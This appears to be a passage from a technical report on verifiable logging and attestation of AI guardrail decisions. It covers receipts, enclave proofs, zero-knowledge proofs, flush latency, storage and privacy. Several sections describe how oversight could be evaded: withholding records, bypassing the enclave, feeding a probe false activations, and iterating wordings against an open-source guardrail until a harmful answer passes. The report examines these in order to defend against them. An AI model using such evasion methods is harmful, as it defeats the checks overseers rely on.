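The proof can be short because the service arranges the entries' hashes in a tree. It hashes neighbouring entries together in pairs, then pairs of those pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. The RFC's sample receipt is for the last of eight entries and contains three hashes: one for entry 7, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entries 1 to 4 together. The reader hashes entry 8 and computes

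h(7–8) = H(h(7) ‖ h(8))

h(5–8) = H(h(5–6) ‖ h(7–8))

root = H(h(1–4) ‖ h(5–8))

Here H is SHA-256, and the formulas leave out some fixed prefixes. If the service's signature is valid for that root, entry 8 was in the log. The reader can do this check without contacting the service. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20.

A valid receipt for a denial shows that the company signed the record and that the service logged it. If the auditor trusts the service's clock, the registration time also serves as an outside timestamp.

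Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", meaning whoever signed it. The receipt therefore doesn't show that the record is true. A company can sign and register an "allow" for a refund that the classifier never examined. The order of entries in the log also doesn't establish that a decision came before a payment, because it may differ from the order in which the company signed them.

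A receipt also can't show that the company registered everything, because the company can withhold some or all of its statements. Suppose it makes 10,000 tool calls and registers an ATTEMPT and an outcome for each, which gives it 20,000 valid receipts. If it leaves out 500 calls, it has 19,000 receipts, all valid. Each receipt proves only that its own entry is in the log, and the service can't detect statements the company didn't send.

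Some logs also let an auditor prove that a particular entry is absent. If the bank's records show that refund 4417 went out, the auditor could use such a proof to show that the company never registered a verdict for it. The auditor needs the bank's list to know which refund to check, so this method depends on a record kept by someone other than the company.

Birkholz and colleagues advise people to reject any signed statement that has no receipt from a service they trust. In software, this puts pressure on the supplier to get a receipt, because the customer can refuse to install a program without one. For refunds, the payment system could fill the customer's role by blocking payment until it has a receipt for the "allow". Nobody fills that role when a refund is denied. The staff member whose refund failed could ask for the receipt, but most would have no reason to.

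A dishonest service could show different logs to different readers. Registering with several services and comparing the roots that different readers received both make this harder. Kamimura acknowledges that the refusal format gives no protection if the company and the service collude. Kamimura also leaves it to auditors to match each ATTEMPT with its outcome, so a valid receipt doesn't mean that anyone has compared the totals.

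The software interface for these services was still a draft in May 2026, when Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026) published a revision of *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*. A company that registers its records now may have to change its software later.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A transparency service can confirm what the company signed, but not what the company's computers did. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried to prove what the computers did in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They considered a person chatting online with a stranger's AI agent, whose developer advertises a guardrail but may have modified it or never switched it on.

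The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a feature of some computers that runs a program in a hardware-isolated area of memory called an enclave. The machine can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running there.

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail and its settings inside a wrapper, a program that handles everything going into and out of the agent, including tool calls if there are any. The wrapper's code is public.
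2. The machine loads the wrapper into the enclave and computes its measurement, m, which is a hash of the program.
3. The developer loads the agent, including its private instructions. This happens after the measurement, so the agent stays secret and m doesn't depend on it.
4. A user sends an input, x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response, r.
5. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r) and asks the machine for an attestation, which contains m and d and carries a signature from the hardware or cloud provider.
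6. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, hashes x and r, and compares both values with the attestation. The user also verifies the signature.

The proof depends on the wrapper's code being public, so that anyone can confirm that it requests an attestation only after the guardrail has run. A matching m shows that this code was running, and a matching d shows that it handled this input and response. The user doesn't have to see the agent or trust the developer's log.

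Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply on messaging platforms, and ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To test whether it detected tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail, and the measurement failed to match in all 10 attempts. Changing a random byte of the attestation invalidated the signature in all 100 attempts, and changing the response produced the wrong hash in all 100. These results show that the software checks what it should, but they were almost certain in advance because any change to the data gives a different hash. The tests didn't cover the harder attacks, which target the hardware or the guardrail's judgement.

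The enclave made the system slower. The table gives average times for chat messages and for factual questions, where a second guardrail searched the web to verify the agent's claims.

| Step | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guardrail on a chat message | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response to a chat message | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact-checking guardrail | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
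| Response to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took the user about 5 milliseconds. The steps for a chat message add up to about 2.5 seconds without the enclave and 3.5 seconds with it. The times for each step varied widely, partly because the models ran on other companies' servers, so the percentages are rough.

The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. That is 18.5 times as much, but a difference of only about 18 cents an hour. The enclave requires a larger machine because the whole guardrail program has to fit in its memory.

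### A valid proof for a harmful answer

The guardrail for chat messages was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. On the test messages, 59 per cent of those it flagged as unsafe really were unsafe (its precision), and it caught 54 per cent of all the unsafe ones (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56.

A perfect classifier would score 1. At this recall, Llama Guard would miss 46 of every 100 unsafe messages, and a user could still receive a valid proof that it had checked each one. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

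Because the guardrail is open source, a dishonest developer can run a private copy and try different wordings until a harmful answer gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users this way while showing them valid proofs. They suggest that users should demand proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested and regard as good practice. In their account, no list of such guardrails exists yet, and they leave it to the community to agree on one.

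Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave in these tests. The wrapper sent each message to a service called OpenRouter and used its answer. The attestation therefore covers the code that called the classifier, but not the classifier's weights. If the service had replaced Llama Guard with a weaker model under the same name, m and d would still have matched. Jin and colleagues state that the user has to decide whether to trust such services. Running the classifier inside the enclave would remove this problem but needs far more memory. At two bytes per parameter, 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB, which is all the memory of the machine the researchers rented.

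A user who relies on the proof is therefore still trusting several people and components.

| What the user trusts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Amazon's measurement and signing key | Somebody could get an attestation for a program that never ran |
| The wrapper's code | The agent could exploit a flaw, skip the guardrail and still get an attestation |
| The services that host the models | A different model could answer under the classifier's name |
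| Whoever reviewed the public code | The "guardrail" in it could be one that never blocks anything |
| The guardrail's accuracy | Harmful answers could pass, each with a valid attestation |

The flaw in the second row is a particular risk with agents that can run commands, because the measurement doesn't cover the agent. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions into the enclave, not programs.

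### Using attestations for refunds

The company could put the software around its classifier in an enclave and send an attestation to the payment system with each refund. The attestation would show that the signing key belonged to a program that calls the classifier first, whereas a signed permission value alone shows only that somebody with the key approved the refund.

The company would need to change three details of the published design. The hash d covers only the input and the response, so two identical requests for a £40 refund would have the same d, and the assistant could reuse the first attestation for the second payment. Adding the ATTEMPT's identifier to the input prevents this, as long as the payment system accepts each identifier only once.

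The hashed response should also include the status of the check. If the classifier timed out and the wrapper failed open, the program would still have run as its public code specified, so the attestation would be valid even though the refund was never checked. An auditor could tell from the code that this was possible, but not whether it had happened to refund 4417.

Finally, the payment system has to reject refunds without an attestation. Otherwise the company could run a second copy of the assistant outside the enclave and send only some refunds through the one inside. Every attestation would be genuine, but the auditor would see only some of the refunds, as with a transparency service that received only some of the records. The wrapper can attest to denials too, since a refusal is also a response, but a denial has no payment to block, so a missing attestation might go unnoticed.

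### Zero-knowledge proofs of a classifier's verdict

If the company had committed to the classifier's weights, a zero-knowledge proof of each verdict could remove the need to trust Amazon. The company could also keep the weights secret, so a dishonest user couldn't practise on a copy. Like an attestation, such a proof would cover only the refunds the company chose to prove.

Proving that a classifier ran is difficult because the classifier does so many operations, and proving each one takes far more computation than doing it. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a classifier the size of Llama Guard does about 16 billion per token, or 8 trillion for a request of 500 tokens.

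Jin and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs "prohibitive" compared with trusted hardware. They say so in passing, cite papers from 2017 and 2024, and didn't measure this themselves, so the remark is weak evidence about what is practical in 2026. A company that wants this kind of proof should ask the vendor how long each proof takes for a classifier of the size the company uses. It should also ask for evidence that the proof covers the verdict the system acted on, which the proofs Beshane removed from RuntimeGuard did not.

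It is easier to prove that a smaller classifier ran, and the linear probes in Anthropic's system may need only a few thousand multiplications each. But a probe's inputs are the main model's internal activations, and a proof about the probe alone wouldn't show that they were genuine. The company could have fed the probe activations from a harmless conversation. Ruling that out would require a proof that also covers the main model, which is much larger than most classifiers.

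Proving only the last step takes far less computation. Suppose the firm that hosts the classifier signs a commitment to the refund's score of 0.62, and the company has already committed to its threshold. The company can then prove that the score is below the threshold without revealing either number. Cryptographers have long been able to prove such comparisons efficiently. Staff could not use the proof to learn how close a request came to a denial, and the auditor could confirm that the company applied the right threshold. The auditor would still have to trust the host's word that the classifier produced the score.

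## What full decision logging costs

Recording every request, check and outcome takes time and storage space. The records can also expose requests that people would not want an employer or a court to read.

### Answering before the record is safe

When a program writes to a log, the operating system usually holds the new entry in memory and copies it to disk a little later. The program can instead force an immediate copy, called a flush, and wait for the disk to confirm it. The company has to decide whether its classifier returns a verdict before or after that confirmation.

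If the classifier returns its verdict before the log entry is flushed to disk, a power failure can erase the record of a decision that the system has already acted on. Suppose the classifier allows refund 4417, the payment goes out, and the classifier's machine loses power a second later. The payment log has the refund, but the classifier's log has no verdict, just as if the refund had never been checked. If the classifier waits for the flush, the record survives, but every refund takes longer.

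Beshane argues that no background queue can remove this trade-off, because the caller always has the answer for a moment before the record is on disk. RuntimeGuard, the prototype that evaluates the same policy text it hashes, leaves the choice to the operator, and its signed receipt records whether the flush had finished. A finished flush protects the record if the machine restarts, but not if the disk fails.

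The number of records at risk depends on the load. A service with 10 million requests a day averages 116 a second. If the operating system copies new records to disk every five seconds, a power failure could erase up to about 580 of them.

### What waiting costs in RuntimeGuard

Beshane measured the delay on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro processor. In the main test, four threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) sent prompts of 2,048 bytes. Each setting had 20 repetitions of 1,000 requests, in random order. The table gives the median across repetitions.

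| Setting | Median latency | Slowest 1% took at least | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation only | 0.94 microseconds | 3.1 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Signed record, no flush | 142 microseconds | 238 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, data flushed | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Signed record, data and file details flushed | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

Requests took about 113 times as long when they waited for the log record to be flushed to disk as when the record was written without a flush, and throughput fell from about 27,200 to about 242 requests a second.

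Adding threads did not increase throughput because RuntimeGuard saves one record at a time. A thread must take a lock, get the next sequence number, write its record and finish the flush before another thread can start. With one thread, this took about 4 ms, which allows about 250 records a second. Four threads still saved about 250 records a second in total, so each request waited for three others and took 16 ms. With eight threads, each request took 32 ms.

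Without the lock, a crash could destroy record 4417 after record 4418 had reached the disk, leaving a gap in the log that an auditor could mistake for a deletion.

The extra time matters less for a slow classifier than the table suggests. The safety guardrail that Jin and colleagues timed took an average of 421 ms per chat message without an enclave, so another 16 ms would add about 4 per cent. Throughput is the more serious limit. A service with 10 million requests a day averages about 116 a second, which is below the limit of 242, but if its busiest hour has three times the average traffic, it has to save about 350 a second.

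The test can't show how such a service would behave in that hour. Each thread sent a new request only after receiving the previous answer, so no more than eight requests were waiting at once. Real users keep sending requests when a system is slow, so the queue grows. Beshane also tested only one policy, a fixed text pattern, on a single machine with no network delay. The results don't include the time needed to run a real classifier or to copy records to a second machine.

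Restarting takes time too. RuntimeGuard took 0.96 seconds to open, validate and sort 100,000 records. The time grew nearly in proportion to the number of records, so a log with 10 million might take about a minute and a half. A fail-closed assistant couldn't issue refunds until the log had loaded, though the company could shorten the wait by starting new log files more often.

### Faster disks and shared flushes

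The rate of safe logging depends on the storage, so 242 requests a second is not a general limit. *Group Commit Self-Clocks* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) measured flushes on two kinds of Amazon storage. A flush took 0.90 ms on a network disk and 0.036 ms on a drive inside the machine. At one record per flush, the network disk could save about 1,100 records a second and the internal drive about 28,000. However, the internal drive is a poor place for the only copy of an audit log, because Amazon doesn't keep the drive's contents after the customer stops the machine.

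A company can also save several records in one flush, a method called group commit. If 20 requests are waiting, one 4 ms flush can cover all of them, and the disk saves about 5,000 records a second instead of 250. Each request still waits until its own record is saved. The records can keep their order, as long as the system withholds every answer in the group if the flush fails.

Group commit needs little tuning. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's simulations, flushing whatever had arrived each time the disk became free came within about 0.1 per cent of the best possible timer. *When AI Agents Commit* reports a design built on the PostgreSQL database that averaged 3.22 ms per commit and peaked at 1,842 commits a second with 32 threads. The hardware and workload differed from Beshane's, so the two results don't show which design is better.

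Hashing is much faster than flushing. *AuditWeave* (2026), a software library for audit records, wrote about 44,600 hash-chained events a second on one processor core, or one every 22 microseconds. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a median of 48 microseconds per event. Roughly one event in 100 took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder then closed and signed a batch, but a live system could do most of that work in the background.

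The company can also limit the wait to actions where losing the record would matter most, such as refunds. For these, the system saves the record to storage before acting, but it can search the company's own files while the record is still in memory.

### Records that disappear under load

A log can lose records without any crash when several processes write to it at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system that checks an AI agent's actions and writes each decision to a shared file. When the test ran one action at a time, every executed action had a complete set of records. With two processes writing at once, 9.66 per cent of the records were lost, rising to 21.93 per cent with four processes and 31.32 per cent with eight.

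Jing fixed this by locking the file, writing each record in a single write and flushing. No records went missing in five repetitions at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The program that read the log had also been skipping damaged lines without warning, so nobody would have learned of them without a separate count.

Overload can cause even larger losses. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports stress tests of software that records what programs ask of an operating system. The researchers' own system, Nitro, lost almost none of its entries, while the other loggers lost between 31 and 98 per cent. An operating system produces far more events than an AI assistant makes tool calls, so these percentages don't predict what the company would lose. But they are a good reason to test the log at its highest expected load and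 compare the number of records sent with the number saved.

A long log can slow down the check. Jing's system searched the log to confirm that nobody had already used an approval. With 50,000 lines, finding a new approval took 164 ms when the program started from the beginning and 0.83 ms when it started from the end. Finding the oldest record still took 228 ms. At 10 million records a day, a log reaches 50,000 lines in about seven minutes, so the company would need an index or a separate table of used approvals.

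### How much space the records need

At 500 bytes each, 10 million records take up 5 GB a day, or about 1.8 TB a year. If the classifier denies 1 per cent of requests, the 100,000 denials take up 50 MB of the daily total, and permitted requests take up the rest.

The assumed record size is realistic. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports 512 bytes per event with hashes and structured fields, compared with 272 for a plain log. But a company that runs three checks and writes one ATTEMPT record, one outcome record and three evaluation records has five records per request, or 25 GB a day. Storing a 2,048-byte prompt for every request would add 20 GB a day.

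Most companies that handle 10 million requests a day can afford storage on this scale. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a year of single records would cost about $37 a month to keep. Backup copies and search indexes would add to this cost.

### Keeping every permission, a sample or a count

Permissions take up most of the space, so a company might want to keep only some of them. The table compares three ways to do this, all of which keep every denial in full.

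| What the company keeps for permissions | Storage per day | Can it show that the classifier checked one given request? |
|---|---|---|
| Every record | 5 GB | Yes |
| A random 1% of records | About 100 MB | Only if the request is in the sample |
| An hourly count and a hash over the batch | About 50 MB | Only if somebody else kept the record and its proof |

A random sample of records is good evidence about a whole day's calls. Suppose an auditor draws 99,000 of a day's 9.9 million permitted calls at random and finds a verdict for every one. The 3/n shortcut used for probes gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the unchecked share of about 0.003 per cent, or 300 calls. But if the company keeps only that sample and a customer disputes a particular refund, there is a 99 per cent chance that the record of that refund is gone.

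The auditor must draw the sample from all the calls that ran, using the payment system's log or the gateway's, because a sample drawn from the verdicts would miss every call where the check was skipped. The auditor must also choose the sample after the checks are done. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could run the classifier only on the calls it knew it would have to show. One solution is to hold all the records for a day and then let the auditor choose which ones to keep.

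Storing a count with a hash takes the least space but also provides the least proof. The hash can confirm that a record belongs to the batch only if someone produces the record. If nobody can, *Agent Flight Recorder* points out, the hash proves that a log existed and its content is gone. The company should hash the count too because, as Kamimura notes, a fixed count can expose the deletion of an ATTEMPT together with its outcome.

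The company could give the proof to somebody with a reason to keep it. When the classifier approves a refund, the payment system could store the evaluation record and, once the batch closes, the hashes that connect it to the batch. In a batch of a million records, each record needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in total, which is more than the record itself. In a batch of 100, each needs only seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

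Smaller batches cost more to publish. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates that publishing batch hashes on a low-cost public blockchain costs $2.30 per 100,000 events, with 100 events in each batch. For 10 million records a day, that would be about $230 a day, far more than the cost of storage. Batches of 1,000 would reduce the fee to about $23 a day. Blockchain fees change, and a timestamping service may be cheaper.

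The cost also depends on how the company hashes a batch. Zhao and colleagues point out that some systems compute a single tag over all the entries. If one entry changes, verification fails for the whole batch and the auditor can't tell which one changed. They report that an earlier system with a tag for every entry needed 5 per cent more storage and 40 per cent more running time.

### What a denied request can reveal

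Denied requests are a small part of the log but often the most sensitive. A staff member might ask the assistant to email a manager about an illness, and the guardrail might block the message because it contains medical details. Someone else might ask for help threatening a colleague. A log that kept the text of every denied request would store both in one place.

Kamimura's format avoids this by storing only a hash of the prompt. The draft also advises companies not to quote the prompt in the written reason for a refusal. A hash hides a long, unusual prompt well, but someone can recover a predictable one by guessing. If staff at a company of 5,000 people often ask "Is [name] on sick leave?", anyone with the log could try every name.

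Kamimura recommends guarding against such guessing with access controls, limits on how often people can query the log, and deleting records after a time. None of these helps once somebody has a copy of the log. Hashing each prompt with its own secret nonce, stored apart from the log, would make guessing infeasible, as it does for a policy commitment. But two identical prompts would then have different hashes, so the company could no longer count how often people repeat a forbidden request.

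Hashing also limits what an auditor can check. The auditor can confirm from the record that the classifier denied a request with a score of 0.93, but can't read the request to judge whether the denial was right. If the person who made the request kept its exact text, the auditor can hash that text and compare the result with the logged hash. Without the text, the company can't use its log to measure how often the classifier refuses harmless requests, or to replay old decisions.

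### Keeping the text under separate keys

A company can keep both the text and some privacy by storing them apart. *Agent Flight Recorder* puts hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the log. It encrypts the full content and keeps it in a separate store. The keys come from a master key in two steps:

batch key = KDF(master key, batch number)

entry key = KDF(batch key, entry identifier)

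A key derivation function (KDF) computes a new key from an old one and can't be run backwards. An auditor investigating three of 1,000 entries receives the keys for those three. The auditor can then read those entries and confirm that they match the hashes in the log, but can't compute the keys for the other 997.

This works as long as the company decides what to disclose, but if a court orders it to hand over a batch key, the recipient can open every entry in that batch.

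Deleting a single entry is awkward for the same reason. Destroying its key achieves nothing, because the company can compute the key again from the batch key. To delete the entry, the company has to destroy the batch key and protect the remaining entries in another way. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves open whether this would satisfy the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An independent random key for each denied request would be easier to delete. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 denials a day would add only 3.2 MB of storage daily.

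Even if the text is encrypted, times show when a person was working, and session numbers connect their requests. A reason code for self-harm beside an employee's name is sensitive even when the original message can't be read. Kamimura recommends using pseudonyms in the log and keeping a separate, restricted list of the people behind them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds encryption of selected fields and access limited to a stated purpose. For example, an engineer looking for a faulty rule could see codes and scores, but only a reviewer handling an appeal could open the text. The system would log each time somebody opened it.

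Companies also need to keep the text and the verdict for different lengths of time. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, but keeps the classification scores for up to seven. If it keeps both for the maximum time, then for the five years after the text is deleted, someone could still count the flagged chats but could not judge whether the flags were right. Kamimura suggests keeping refusal records for at least six months in a voluntary scheme, two years where regulations require records, and five years for the highest assurance. A company should keep the text at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

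### The case for recording less

There are good reasons not to keep a full log. A court or regulator can demand it. If it contains 40 refused requests in which one employee threatened another, the company may have to explain why nobody acted on the threats. Staff who know that their employer keeps each refused request may also stop asking the assistant about illness, debt or a dispute with a manager. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) concludes that agents need reliable logs, but that logging must be selective because the logs may contain sensitive user data.

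Many records will also go unread. At 30 seconds each, one day's 100,000 denials would take a person 833 hours to review. Better structure makes relevant records easier to find. In one synthetic test for *Agent Flight Recorder*, a text search for a guardrail's decision returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. Searching a dedicated field returned just that entry. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in a real investigation.

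These objections are strongest against storing text, and much weaker against a 500-byte record with a verdict and a reason code. Recording nothing is also legally risky, because the company then can't show that it checked a refund that turned out to be fraudulent.

In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes recording more when the risk is higher. Some events would always need a record, including human approvals and rejections, tool calls with special privileges, and exceptions to the policy. Others would need one when something looks unusual, such as repeated failed tool calls. A component called the historian could flag further events that may matter later. For events of low relevance, the company could keep a sample of them or a hash of the whole batch.

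The historian could create a new kind of non-event, because a request that it wrongly considers unimportant may leave no individual record. Brömme therefore requires a signed record of its classifications, with reasons. The model also has a measure of coverage for the mandatory events:

C = M / N

Here N is the number of events that should have a record and M is the number that do. If the bank lists 4,000 refunds and the log has verdicts for 3,996, C is 3,996/4,000, or 0.999. N has to come from an independent source such as the bank, because if it came from the log, events without records would be missing from both counts. Brömme's paper is a conceptual draft with no tests.

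As an example of a risk-based log, suppose that 500,000 of the service's 10 million daily requests are refunds, bulk deletions or emails to outsiders. For simplicity, assume all the denials are among the other 9.5 million.

| Requests | What the company keeps | When it flushes | Storage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 high-risk calls | Every record | Before the action | 250 MB |
| 100,000 denials | Every record, with encrypted text for the appeal period | In groups | 50 MB, plus the text |
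| 9.4 million low-risk permissions | All records for a week, then a 1% sample and hourly counts | In groups | 47 MB after the first week |

After the first week, each day's records take up about 347 MB instead of 5 GB. The high-risk calls average about six a second, so even RuntimeGuard could flush each one separately. The company should define the risk categories in its policy commitment, because otherwise it could later move an embarrassing type of request into the low-risk group.

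The drawback of this saving is that if a search everyone considered harmless exposes a confidential file, and nobody notices for a month, the company will probably be unable to show whether the classifier checked the search.
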